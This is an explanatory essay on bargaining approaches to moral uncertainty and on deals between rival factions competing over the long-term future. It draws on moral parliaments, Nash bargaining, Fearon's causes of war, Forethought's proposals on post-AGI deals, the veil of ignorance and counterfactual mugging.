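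The lottery gives a large majority a reason to negotiate. Suppose 90 delegates support one theory and 10 support another. Each side values its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0, and a compromise is worth 0.95 to the majority and 0.5 to the minority. Under ordinary voting, the majority would win and get 1, so it would ignore the compromise. Under proportional chances voting, the majority's expected value without a deal is only 0.9, because the minority's favourite has a one-in-ten chance of winning. The minority's expected value is 0.1. If all 100 delegates vote for the compromise, it is certain to win, and both sides do better than they would expect to without a deal.

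Delegates may not always be able to make such deals, and then the draw could select an option that almost all of them oppose. Newberry and Ord address this as Bostrom did, by letting the option with the most votes win without telling the delegates.

Kaczmarek and colleagues note that their lottery tickets are quite similar to Newberry and Ord's proposal, and their second version avoids a dangerous draw in much the same way. But they use the Nash product to calculate which deal the representatives reach, while Newberry and Ord leave that to the reader's judgement.

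This matters in the case of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. But the 40 delegates who care only about human welfare rank the curry last, since Kira would enjoy it least. They can give the pork pie what they believe is a 40 percent chance by voting for it. If dinner is the only motion, they have no reason to give up that chance, however mild their preference looks to an outsider. A deal would have to offer them votes on something they care about more. The curry is therefore a sensible result if the parliament has many more decisions to make, but not obviously if it meets only to choose dinner.

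Participants in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* raised a similar problem. If there is only one decision to make, perhaps on the person's deathbed, the slightly more probable theory can determine the outcome even if the choice barely matters by its standards and the result is terrible by the other theory's. Another participant pointed out that a small minority might never win a vote under the hidden rule, without its delegates ever knowing why.

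Deciding by majority can also make the parliament's preferences cyclic. Newberry and Ord give an example with three equally probable theories. From best to worst, the first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. When only two options are available at a time, two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A person who faced these choices one after another could end up back where they started. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect. It arises because the larger side always wins, the same rule that removes the danger of a bad draw. If the person really drew lots, each choice would be a gamble with odds of two to one, and the parliament would never declare one option better than the other.

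### Lloyd's property rights approach

Lloyd's earlier property rights approach resembles the moral marketplace theory and starts from the same idea of ownership. Societies never have enough resources to satisfy everyone, and one response is to decide who owns what and let people trade. Lloyd applies this response to the theories in a person's mind, giving them money for divisible choices and lottery tickets for the rest.

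The representatives can own working time as well as money. In one example, Kathleen is choosing a career and deciding where to donate, and is torn between a theory that favors global health and one that favors future generations. On the global health theory, the world mainly needs donations, while on the future generations theory, it mainly needs people like her to do climate research. The future generations representative can therefore buy some of the global health representative's working hours with its share of her wealth and wages. Kathleen then spends a larger share of her career on climate research than her credence in the future generations theory, and all her donations go to global health. If she can't do research part-time and the global health representative won't sell all its hours, she works in software and divides her donations by credence.

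Lloyd uses a rule called Position Maximin instead of the Nash product, because the Nash product can't handle theories that rank gambles by anything other than their average utility. Position Maximin needs only a ranking. We list the efficient deals that are no worse for either side than the fallback. For each deal, we work out what fraction of the list each representative considers no better than that deal. We then choose the deal whose lower fraction is highest.

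In the fertility case with equal credences, the list runs from spending 23 percent on fertility and the rest on nets to spending 23 percent on contraception and the rest on nets. Putting everything into nets falls in the middle, so each representative likes it at least as much as half of the list, and no other deal does as well for the less satisfied side. Nash's method gives the same answer, and the two also agree at 80 percent credence in total utilitarianism, where both put about 44 percent of the money into nets. The drawback is that the result depends on how we count deals. Counting them is fairly natural for a sum of money, but with a short list of separate options, adding a few near-copies of one option can change the result.

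Contracts can also cover future decisions, so that each theory has the most influence over the decisions to which it gives the most weight. In one of Lloyd's examples, a person with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now and 100 later. The first theory gives most weight to the first decision, and the second theory to the second. If the money is divided between the theories both times, the result is worth 750 by each theory's standards. If each theory instead has full control of the decision to which it gives more weight, the result is worth 1,100 by each theory's standards.

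It is less clear what should happen to such a contract when the facts change. In another example, the second 100 units have only a 20 percent chance of arriving. One representative gives up its say over the money available now in return for the other's promise to spend about 75 of the later units, if they arrive, on the purchase the first prefers. Lloyd argues that if the units do arrive, the person should follow what the representatives would have agreed had they known the money was coming, rather than the old contract. The first representative's purchase then gets only about 55 units, because the early concession earns a smaller share of the later money when that money is certain. Likewise, a person who has largely given up a theory should act as though they had always had their present credences.

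By contrast, the lottery proposal for rival factions keeps the old odds after everyone knows who has won. Lloyd's rule is easier to accept inside one mind, where a disappointed representative is imaginary. A real faction that had made a concession under the earlier contract would have reason to complain.

### Whether proportional shares are simply assumed

All of these methods give a theory with 60 percent credence 60 percent of something before the bargaining starts. A critic can object that they assume the proportional split, which a theory of moral uncertainty should explain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt at least derive proportional shares in some cases, by putting credences into the bargaining weights. The moral marketplace theory divides Jane's money in proportion to her credences only because it starts by handing out the money that way.

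Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that the theory builds in proportional division as the default. They think the market analogy justifies it, since each representative is spending what it owns. The analogy explains why owners may refuse a bad deal, but not why ownership should follow credence, since people in real markets don't own things in proportion to how likely they are to be right.

They also appeal to intuition and practice. Many people think Jane should divide her donations, and the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, appear to follow a similar principle. However, people also like to divide things when they have no good reason to. Lloyd mentions that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered one bond fund and four stock funds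 put four fifths into stocks. He replies that the intuition about moral theories survives reflection much better than the one about investments. That is one philosopher's report, and other people's intuitions may fade on reflection.

A better defence starts from the problem of counting theories and derives proportional shares from two simpler assumptions. The first is that a theory's share depends only on the credence in it. The second is that splitting a theory into several variants doesn't change the total share. Ten theories with 10 percent credence each must then get a tenth of the resources each. A theory with 60 percent credence could be split into six variants with 10 percent each, so it must get six tenths. The same reasoning works for any other credence, as long as a higher credence never means a smaller share.

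This argument applies equally to money, chances and votes, so it gives no reason to hand out one rather than another. It also won't persuade anyone who thinks a theory should get a larger share when more is at stake by that theory's standards, because they reject the first assumption. Defenders of the marketplace can answer that stakes still matter once trading begins, because a representative can gain influence over the decisions that are most important under its theory by giving up influence over others.

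## Rival factions competing for control of the future

When the parties are real factions, the odds in the lottery are a forecast of an actual contest. A faction's claim on the future then depends on how likely it is to win, not on how good its values are. Tomasik has serious reservations about space colonisation but would let others pursue it in return for safeguards against future suffering. He thinks such bargains make sense even for someone who gives no weight to what the other side wants.

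### Uneven odds in the race between ecologists and welfarists

Tomasik imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists in an evenly matched race to build the first artificial general intelligence. A compromise is worth 60 to each faction, while fighting on is worth 50. Both can gain from compromise because the ecologists care about some parts of nature more than others. They might value the diversity of species more than the number of animals, and large animals more than termites. The welfarists could therefore get rid of 60 percent of suffering wild animals, starting with the ones the ecologists value least.

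Each further reduction costs the ecologists more than the last. Tomasik illustrates this with the frontier

e = 100 − a²/100,

where a is the welfarists' utility and e is the ecologists'. Raising the welfarists' utility from 0 to 10 costs the ecologists 1 unit, while raising it from 90 to 100 costs them 19.

Now suppose the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning. The lottery is worth 20 to the welfarists and 80 to the ecologists, and the Nash solution maximizes

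(a − 20) × (20 − a²/100).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 3a² − 40a − 2,000 = 0, so a is about 33 and e is about 89.

| Outcome | Welfarists | Ecologists |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting on | 20 | 80 |
| Best deal for the ecologists that the welfarists would accept | 20 | 96 |
| Nash solution | 33 | 89 |
| Best deal for the welfarists that the ecologists would accept | 45 | 80 |

The Nash solution raises the welfarists' utility by two thirds and the ecologists' by a ninth. The welfarists do well because the concessions they want most urgently reduce the ecologists' utility least.

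However, the factions might not reach this point. Tomasik notes that any deal on the frontier between the two extremes in the table can be an equilibrium. If the ecologists insist on 95, the welfarists must either accept the 22 this leaves them or ruin the deal by asking for more. The factions can therefore agree that fighting is wasteful and still disagree about the terms.

### Why states fight when both would gain from a deal

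If war is a costly lottery, two states should both prefer a peaceful split to fighting whenever it gives the first state a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂, where p is the first state's chance of winning and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' costs of war. Fearon asks why wars still happen. In one of his examples, two parties can divide $100 peacefully or pay $20 each to fight over it, with even odds of winning everything. A fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. States can therefore have a reason to avoid a war even when both expect it to be worth its cost. If the first party's chance of winning were 80 percent, both would prefer a split that gave that party between $60 and $100.

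Fearon considers three reasons why rational states might fight anyway. One is that each state has private information about its strength and determination and an incentive to misrepresent it. If both parties in the example were sure of winning, each would value a fight at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. In 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan knew more about both armies than Russia did. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and revealing the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

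A second reason is that states may be unable to commit to a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather they both live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate.

States face this problem when striking first gives a large advantage. Suppose war would use up 10 percent of the prize for each state, and each has an even chance of winning if both attack at once. Both would accept any share between 40 and 60 percent. But if the state that strikes first wins 65 percent of the time, each needs at least 55 percent of the prize to prefer not to attack. No division gives both that much, although many divisions would be better for both than war.

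Tomasik compares the race to build the first general AI to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. He hopes that the many smaller steps along the way will let the factions reward cooperation and punish cheating. Fearon's gunslinger example shows that such rewards and punishments can work only while no single step is decisive.

Commitment also fails when power is shifting. Suppose two factions are dividing an income that arrives every year, and each values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. Keeping all of it forever is then worth ten times one year's income. The declining faction has a 50 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 20 percent chance from next year on, and a war would cost it one year's income.

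- Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 years' income to the declining faction.
- If it waits, its rival can give it at most all of this year's income. From next year, the rival will offer only enough to prevent a war, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. The total is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

The declining faction therefore attacks. Both factions would prefer a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, but the rising faction can't commit to keeping it. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears being attacked. He thinks such fears made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, because Russia was growing stronger and couldn't credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans.

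The third reason, which Fearon finds the least convincing, is that the parties may be unable to divide what they're fighting over. Powell (2006) argues that this indivisibility is really a commitment problem too. If two rivals can't share a throne, they could draw lots for it and avoid the costs of war, but only if the loser would accept the result. The lottery proposal has the same problem if the parties fail to agree and have to hold the draw.

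Some factions may also refuse to put a price on what they want. Tomasik cites evidence that offering people money to give up a sacred value makes them less willing to compromise, although they are more open to trading one sacred value for another. Ecologists who would not trade a rainforest for any number of planets might still give up one ecosystem to protect another.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

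Forethought considers deals that rivals could make before an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI. In its example of the United States and China, where the winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1, each power's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources. If p is the chance that the United States wins, the contest is worth 4p to the United States and 4(1 − p) to China. The guaranteed amounts that would be just as good are

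10^(4p) for the United States and 10^(4(1 − p)) for China.

If the two powers have 10,000 units to divide, the surplus is what remains after each receives its guaranteed amount. The last column of the table gives the Nash solution with the contest as the fallback.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus | US share, Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
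| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 50% |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 | 78% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 | 88% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 | 94% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 | 98% |

Forethought points out that both powers would prefer an even split to the contest if the US chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent. But they may not agree to one, because a power with an 80 percent chance of winning could hold out for more. The Nash solution gives that power a 78 percent share.

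The surplus also tends to shrink as the parties learn more about who will win. Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning, and news next year has a two-thirds chance of raising that to 95 percent and a one-third chance of lowering it to 50 percent. The average chance of winning is still 80 percent, but the expected surplus falls from 8,409 to 5,726 units. Forethought shows that new information never raises the expected surplus in this model.

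Forethought finds that if the powers would always divide the surplus in the same way, the weaker one prefers an early deal to waiting in the hope of better odds, while the stronger one has a reason to hold out. But the weaker power can offer the stronger one a larger share of the surplus to settle now, which leaves both better off than if they had waited.

These results depend on how quickly extra resources lose their value. If utilities were linear and the contest used up or destroyed nothing, the powers would gain almost nothing from a deal, whatever their odds of winning, and so would lose nothing by waiting. Logarithmic utility is plausible for a government that mainly wants security and prosperity for its citizens, since a tiny fraction of the reachable galaxies could provide both. It is less plausible for a faction that wants to fill those galaxies with something it values.

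Forethought also has impartial reasons for favouring such a deal. If one power controlled everything, it could impose its values and people would have nowhere else to go. With two systems, people could compare them, and groups with different moral views could trade.

Two other kinds of deal in the essay are bets on what the future will be like:

- In the first, the parties don't know how many resources there will be. Annie and Bob will each have either 100 units or 10, with equal probability. Annie cares only about the average, while Bob has logarithmic utility. If Bob pays Annie 30 units in the rich future and Annie pays Bob 8 in the poor one, her average rises from 55 to 66. Bob's prospects improve from the equivalent of a guaranteed 32 units to about 35.
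- In the second, the parties bet on a moral question. Ava thinks there is a 10 percent chance that resources can do a hundred times more good than usual, because a particular moral theory is correct. Ben cares equally about both cases. Each will have 50 units either way. If Ben gives Ava all his units in the high-stakes case in return for 6 of hers in the other, her expected impact nearly doubles from 545 to about 1,040, and his expected resources rise slightly from 50 to 50.4.

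A moral bet needs a judge that both sides trust, and Forethought suggests that a future AI system could be that judge. Rival factions could use such bets to concentrate their influence in the futures they care about most, without first deciding whose values are correct.

The first of Forethought's two main objections to early deals is that no court can make a great power keep its word. The two powers could grow in step, so that neither could win with a single act of cheating. This would address the gunslingers' problem, but only if each could see what the other was building. They could also give AI systems the power to enforce the deal, even against the governments that built them. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's short summary of the essay, replied that powerful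 parties have often broken earlier deals.

The second objection is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. Forethought is concerned about people who later realise that their reasoning was poor from the start, not those who regret a bet only because they lost. Someone might sell a claim to future resources because they can't imagine using it, and later think of many uses. Safeguards could include testing whether people understand the deal, cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when made, and limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10 percent of their eventual claim. None of these is fully reliable, and each would also block some good deals.

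Tomasik also favours settling early, for a different reason. He thinks it would be easiest to divide the reachable universe before anyone sends out the first self-replicating probes. Afterwards, a message from the farthest parts of our supercluster of galaxies would take 55 million years to reach its centre, and nobody could easily check whether those in distant galaxies were keeping a bargain. The factions could allocate regions in advance or send the same compromise everywhere. Either plan would have to hold even if the values of the minds carrying it out changed, and Tomasik expects such changes to be very hard to prevent.

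### Alliances among three or more factions

When there are more than two factions, a deal that all of them prefer to an open contest may still fail because some of them could do better by forming an alliance without the rest. Suppose three equally strong factions are dividing 100 units, and any two of them could form an alliance with a 90 percent chance of taking everything. To keep a pair from leaving, a deal must give that pair at least 90 units, so the three possible pairs' shares would have to total at least 270. But each faction belongs to two pairs, so those shares always total 200. Whatever the division, at least one pair would do better by leaving.

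An equal split would be stable if an alliance won only two thirds of the time, because the split already gives each pair 67 units. The problem arises when allies' chance of winning together is greater than the sum of their separate chances.

An alliance between two factions is risky, however, because the stronger may turn on the weaker once they have defeated the third. A faction that expects this might prefer to keep all three competing, even if its prospective partner offers good terms.

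*Multiple Threats to Peace* (Ray 2010) shows that a similar problem can arise without alliances. Groups defined by religion, class or region can each fight the rest of society for control of its resources. Each side decides how hard to fight, and each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. Members of a small group fight hard because each would receive a large share after a victory. If the cost of effort rises with its square, a group with a tenth of the population has a 25 percent chance of defeating the rest. After the cost of its effort is subtracted, the group can expect the equivalent of about 16 percent of the resources, more than its 10 percent share of the population.

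Society could give any one of these groups enough to avoid conflict with it. But if society consists of ten such groups, their demands add up to 156 percent of all resources, so no division can prevent every conflict.

In Ray's model, this happens with divisible resources. If the groups are fighting over something shared, such as the official religion, and can compensate each other with money, having many groups makes peace easier. In *More dangerous than dyads*, Gallop (2016) finds the opposite. Three states can always divide a resource in a way they all prefer to war, but may have no such settlement when they disagree about a policy. The results differ partly because small groups fight unusually hard for divisible resources in Ray's model, while the states in Gallop's have fixed strengths and can't pay each other for policy concessions.

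Suppose three equally strong factions want a policy set at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a scale, and fighting harms each participant as much as moving the policy 0.05 further from its ideal. If the first faction attacked the middle one, with even odds of winning, the policy would end up 0.25 from the first faction's ideal on average. The harm from fighting brings its expected loss to 0.30, so it would refuse any policy above 0.30. By the same reasoning, the third faction would refuse any policy below 0.70, so no policy is acceptable to both.

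That calculation assumes the remaining faction stays out of the fight. Here it would join, because the average policy would be 0.75 from its ideal if it stayed out, but 0.5 away if it fought, plus a cost of 0.05. Both outer factions prefer a policy of 0.5 to a three-way fight, so the threat of intervention would prevent war. Gallop also lets the third state join and finds other combinations of strengths, costs and aims that still lead to war.

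Gallop reports that about 15 percent of military disputes with more than two participants become wars, compared with 2 percent of disputes between two. Serious disputes may attract more participants, so the number of participants might not explain the whole difference.

A lottery with fixed odds removes one of these dangers, because allies can't raise their joint chance of winning above the sum of their separate chances. But they can still gain by pooling their chances. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes one group that values bliss and another that values wisdom. A society that is both blissful and wise could satisfy both groups. Suppose these groups and a group of paperclip makers each have a one-third chance of winning, and each would pursue only its own goal if it won alone.

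The lottery is then worth one third to each group. If s is the fraction of resources that goes to the blissful and wise society, the Nash solution maximizes

(s − 1/3)² × (2/3 − s),

which gives s = 5/9. But if the first two groups promise each other that whichever of them wins will build the shared society, each can expect two thirds. They would reject the three-way deal and rely on their combined chance. If they bargain as a single party from the start, the division is two thirds for the shared society and one third for paperclips. The lottery therefore needs a rule about whether factions can pool their chances before the bargaining begins.

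Tomasik suggests that individuals who each want only an immortal copy of themselves might form a group to make bargaining easier, much as people buy insurance through a group plan. He also notes that theorists have proposed at least three rules for dividing the gains among several parties when utility isn't freely transferable, and that these rules can give different answers.

### Power or an equal say

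Tomasik concedes that these bargains amount to "might makes right", although democratic ideas suggest that everyone should have an equal say. Even if a faction cares equally about every living thing, its share of the compromise will depend on its strength.

*A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2008) gives power an even larger role. Suppose two siblings are dividing an inheritance of 10 euros. If they went to court, one would expect 2 euros, the other would expect 1, and legal fees would consume the rest. Nash's solution divides the 7 euros saved equally, so the siblings get 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics argue that power should affect the division of the savings too. The siblings can first guarantee each other 2 euros and 1 euro. They would then face a similar dispute over the remaining 7, which leads them to guarantee 4 and 2, and so on. They end up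 with 6.67 and 3.33, in proportion to their power.

Esteban and Sákovics describe agreements that people could reach, but do not defend them as fair. Following the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, they start from the conflict that would occur without an agreement, and they think any moral criticism should focus on that starting point. They cite the economist John Roemer, who similarly doubts that a bargain has much moral content unless society has first redistributed what the parties own. On this view, using the odds of winning as a fallback carries over any injustice that produced those odds.

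Power and fairness don't always conflict. Tomasik imagines a farmer who still supports slavery. Opponents of slavery have far more power than the farmer, so a compromise between the two sides would be more than 99 percent against slavery. But if slaveholders had the power, the compromise would be just as lopsided in favor of slavery.

An equal say for everyone can mean dividing the future by headcount. Suppose a faction with a tenth of the population has an 80 percent chance of winning. If its utility is linear in resources, it will refuse anything less than 80 percent of them. With the logarithmic utility in Forethought's example, it would accept 16 percent, but not the 10 percent it would get by headcount. If the faction cares only about its own share, it would therefore agree to a division by headcount only if the balance of power changed before the bargaining started.

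One argument for equal terms is based on what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. As Forethought explains, the economist John Harsanyi showed that, under certain assumptions, they would choose the arrangement that maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utility, while the philosopher John Rawls thought they would protect the worst off. Uncertainty about who will win the future only partly resembles this ignorance, because the United States and China would still know which country they were and how good their chances looked. A faction with a 5 percent chance of winning knows it is weak, so it can't demand the terms it would get if nobody knew the odds.

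Another approach is to give everyone an equal claim and let people trade. Forethought imagines a government that assigns every citizen the same number of "star credits", each representing a fraction of the stars it controls. Russia tried something similar in the 1990s, giving all citizens vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely wealthy. Limits on sales could keep claims more equal, but would also prevent people from trading what they value less for what they value more.

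Giving people equal votes is different from giving them equal claims to resources. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought warns that a majority could ban something it barely cares about, even if a minority values it highly. If the minority had its own claim to some of the resources, it would at least have something to trade.

Proponents of an equal say also have to decide who counts. *Convergence and Compromise* notes that groups facing discrimination have often won better treatment by speaking up for themselves, but that chickens can't do this and people might design digital minds never to do it. The wild animals in Tomasik's race have no power and no vote, so they depend on the welfarists to bargain for them. Dividing the future by headcount would help the animals only if they were counted, and the ecologists and welfarists might also disagree about whether to count them.

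## Why a party that has already won might accept the lottery

Suppose two parties with equal odds of winning are competing for 100 units of a resource. Each party's utility is the square root of the fraction it gets, so all 100 units are worth 1 and 50 units are worth about 0.71. Before anyone knows who will win, the contest is worth 0.5 to each party. Either would accept as few as 25 units instead, so both would prefer an even split to the contest.

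Ex post, once the first party has won, it has no such reason to share.

| Situation | Value to first party | Value to second party |
|---|---|---|
| No deal, before the contest | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even split | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| No deal, after the first party has won | 1 | 0 |

The winner can keep all 100 units by refusing to bargain, and it would lose half of them under an even split. An even split therefore fails the requirement that no party end up worse off than it would be without a deal. The only division that meets this requirement gives the winner everything.

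Once the contest is over, neither party can bring about the lottery by breaking off the talks, as either could have before, and a loser who breaks them off gets nothing. Nash's formula would still give an even split if we put in (0.5, 0.5), but that point no longer describes what would happen if the talks failed.

The winner might share resources because it fears sabotage, but it would then be responding to what the loser can still do, regardless of each side's earlier odds of winning. Those odds give the winner a reason to accept the lottery only if it committed to the lottery earlier, or has a moral or decision-theoretic reason to act as though it had.

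### Binding the winner in advance

A deal to share the prize resembles insurance. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, the game theorist Binmore (2007) imagines two foragers, Adam and Eve, who look for food separately. On some days only one of them finds any. Neither knows beforehand who will be lucky, so both want a rule for sharing. Vampire bats share food in a similar way. A bat that goes without blood for about sixty hours will probably die, and well-fed bats regurgitate blood for hungry roostmates, especially those that have helped them before.

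The lucky forager shares because their luck may change. Suppose two parties held a new contest for 100 units every year, and neither would ever share again after a breach. A winner who shared would give up 0.29 in utility this year but could expect 0.71 a year afterward instead of 0.5. Sharing would be worthwhile if the winner valued next year's utility at least 59 percent as much as this year's. This is an example of the folk theorem, a general result in game theory that patient parties who can watch each other closely can sustain almost any mutually beneficial arrangement without outside enforcement.

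A contest for the long-term future might happen only once. The winner would then have no later contest to worry about, so someone else would have to punish it for breaking the deal. The penalty would have to be worse for the winner than handing over the 50 units it had promised. Even if a winner caught cheating would lose everything, it would do better to cheat unless its chance of being caught was above about 29 percent. But anyone able to take half the resource from a party that controls all of it would have to be stronger than that party, which would then not really have won. This is a severe form of Fearon's commitment problem, which is why Forethought considers having AI systems enforce such deals.

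The parties would also have to agree on what counts as victory and check that neither could disable the enforcement system. Afterwards, someone would have to find out how much the winner controlled, since it could hide some of its gains.

Promises alone would be weak evidence of what a party intends to do. Binmore illustrates this with a game in which Adam and Eve can hunt a stag together or hunt hares separately. Adam gains if Eve hunts the stag, whatever he plans to do, so she can't infer his plans from his assurances. Likewise, a party that intends to keep everything has a reason to promise to share, because the promise might persuade its rival to be generous, and the party gives up nothing by having made it if it loses.

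Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) distinguishes two meanings of binding yourself. You might have an extra option now that leads directly to the result of a plan, or you might have the willpower to carry out the plan later. Schwarz compares the first kind to turning your future self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without making a new decision based on its own information and goals. A faction that relies on willpower faces the added risk that the leaders who made the promise will no longer be in charge when it wins.

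If a commitment holds, the parties don't need the lottery after the contest. They used it to agree on a division beforehand, when it was still a real forecast, and only have to carry out that agreement. A loser who made no deal needs a different argument to persuade the winner to accept the lottery.

### Luck and the veil of ignorance

Such a loser could say that the winner was only lucky, and that luck gives nobody a right to the prize. Harsanyi's and Rawls's thought experiments offer one way to develop this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes Rawls's version, in which people behind a "veil of ignorance" know general facts about psychology and economics but nothing about their own characteristics or history. Harsanyi, quoted in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Kariv and Zame, 2009), also wanted people to choose without knowing "even their own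 personal talents and abilities".

Suppose the chooser has an equal chance of turning out to be the winner or the loser. If the winner keeps a fraction x of the resource, the chooser's expected utility is

½ × √x + ½ × √(1 − x),

which is largest when x is one half. Protecting the worst off, as Rawls proposed, also leads to an even split. When the odds were even, then, both methods recommend what the parties would have accepted before the contest.

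The results differ when the odds were uneven. At odds of 80 to 20, bargaining from the lottery gave the stronger party about 82 percent. Behind the veil, the answer is still an even split, because the chooser doesn't know which party was stronger. This is a problem for defending the lottery as fair. If winning by luck gives no right to the prize, it is hard to see why being stronger by luck should give a right to most of it. Arguing that the stronger party earned its advantage doesn't clearly help, because the winner could say the same about its victory.

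We could try to account for the odds by giving the chooser an 80 percent chance of turning out to be the stronger party. The chooser's best division then gives the stronger party 94 percent with square-root utility, everything with linear utility, and exactly 80 percent with logarithmic utility. A veil of this kind therefore leads to proportional shares only in special cases.

The answer also depends on how the chooser deals with uncertainty. Gaus and Thrasher (2015), in *Rational choice and the original position*, contrast Harsanyi's assumption of equal probabilities with Rawls's focus on the worst case. If utility is linear, every division has the same average utility, so Harsanyi's chooser doesn't mind if the winner keeps everything, while Rawls's still insists on an even split. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, adds that Lara Buchak has used the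 veil to defend a position between these two, and that a chooser who dislikes unknown probabilities would favour a form of egalitarianism.

Even if we settle on one of these answers, the winner can still ask why a choice it never made should bind it. Binmore points out that people who buy insurance don't know whether they will be lucky, whereas someone who uses the veil has to pretend not to know. Rawls thought that people have a natural duty to comply with just institutions, and Harsanyi relied on a "moral commitment" to the imagined agreement. Binmore regards both the duty and the commitment as inventions with no real enforcement behind them.

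The loser gets even less under Binmore's own theory. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) argues that fairness norms that work without outside enforcement give people gains over their current situation in proportion to how worthy others consider them. After a total victory, the winner has nothing to gain, so the loser gains nothing either. Measuring gains from the parties' situation before the contest would change the result, but we would again need a reason to start from that earlier situation.

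Sacconi (2025) argues that an impartial agreement can itself motivate people to comply, even without material incentives, if they believe that others will comply too. That might explain why some people keep fair agreements when nobody can punish them. The argument is harder to apply to a party that has already won, because it requires the parties to start from symmetrical positions, and odds of 80 to 20 are not symmetrical. A loser with no resources also has little left to do to comply.

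*In front of and behind the veil of ignorance* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants' views on redistribution became more extreme as they became more certain of their incomes. Most seemed to want redistribution as insurance against bad luck. A substantial minority proposed levels of redistribution that went against their financial interests, but these were mainly the people with the least to lose, whereas the winner of a contest for everything has the most to lose.

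However, sharing may reduce such a winner's utility very little. In Forethought's example with logarithmic utility, giving up half of 10,000 units lowers the winner's utility from 4 to 3.7 and raises the loser's from 0 to 3.7. If their utility scales are comparable, the winner would prefer to share if it cared about its rival's utility even a tenth as much as its own. Such concern might be a loser's most realistic hope. But the winner would have the same concern for a rival who never had a chance of winning, so the old odds wouldn't affect how much it shared.

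### Counterfactual mugging

The remaining argument appeals to the winner's own goals. It comes from a thought experiment in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict your decisions, tells you it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again, and nothing good will come of paying.

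Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. As LessWrong's page on the problem notes, people generally agree that you should commit yourself to paying if you get the chance. They disagree about what to do if you hear of the game only after the coin has landed.

Updateless decision theory recommends paying. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which first described the theory, treats a choice as fixing what a decision procedure does everywhere it is used, including inside Omega's prediction. The agent chooses the response with the highest expected utility across all the possibilities it started with, including those its observations have since ruled out. In the simpler description given in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), an agent that never committed itself realises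 that it would have liked to, and acts as though it had.

In our contest, the winner is in the position of the person who saw tails. It has to give up 50 units because its rival would have done the same if the rival had won. If each party would share with a rival that would have shared with it, a policy of sharing is worth 0.71 to each, compared with 0.5 for keeping everything, so an updateless winner would share.

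This argument suits the lottery proposal better than the veil does, because it accounts for the odds of winning. A party that had an 80 percent chance of winning would reject a policy of sharing evenly, since a guaranteed half is worth 0.71 to it, less than the 0.8 the contest was worth. It would agree to a policy of keeping 82 percent, which is worth about 0.91.

But real contests have no Omega, so the winner gains from a policy of sharing only if that policy affects whether its rival would have shared. If the rival would have shared anyway, or would have kept everything anyway, the best policy is to keep everything. At even odds with square-root utility, a policy of sharing is worthwhile only if it makes the rival more than 41 percentage points more likely to have shared. With linear utility, even a perfect link between the two policies makes sharing only as good as keeping everything.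 An updateless party that wants as many galaxies as possible therefore has no reason to split them with a rival that wants the same, unless they can trade or would otherwise have to fight.

LessWrong also describes a symmetric version, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid after the other result. Someone who would pay in both cases always ends up $9,900 richer, so paying makes sense even if they don't care about a world that never happened. A winner who shares with its rival gets no such reward, because its policy would have benefited it only if it had lost.

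### Objections from a winner that never agreed

The winner could reply that it made no deal and so owes nothing. A reader of Nesov's post tested this argument with a more ordinary case. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Some readers thought you owed Bob the $100. Others pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and that he might have given you the winnings whether or not you would have paid for a losing ticket. Our contest differs from this case because the loser is the winner's rival and spent nothing on its behalf.

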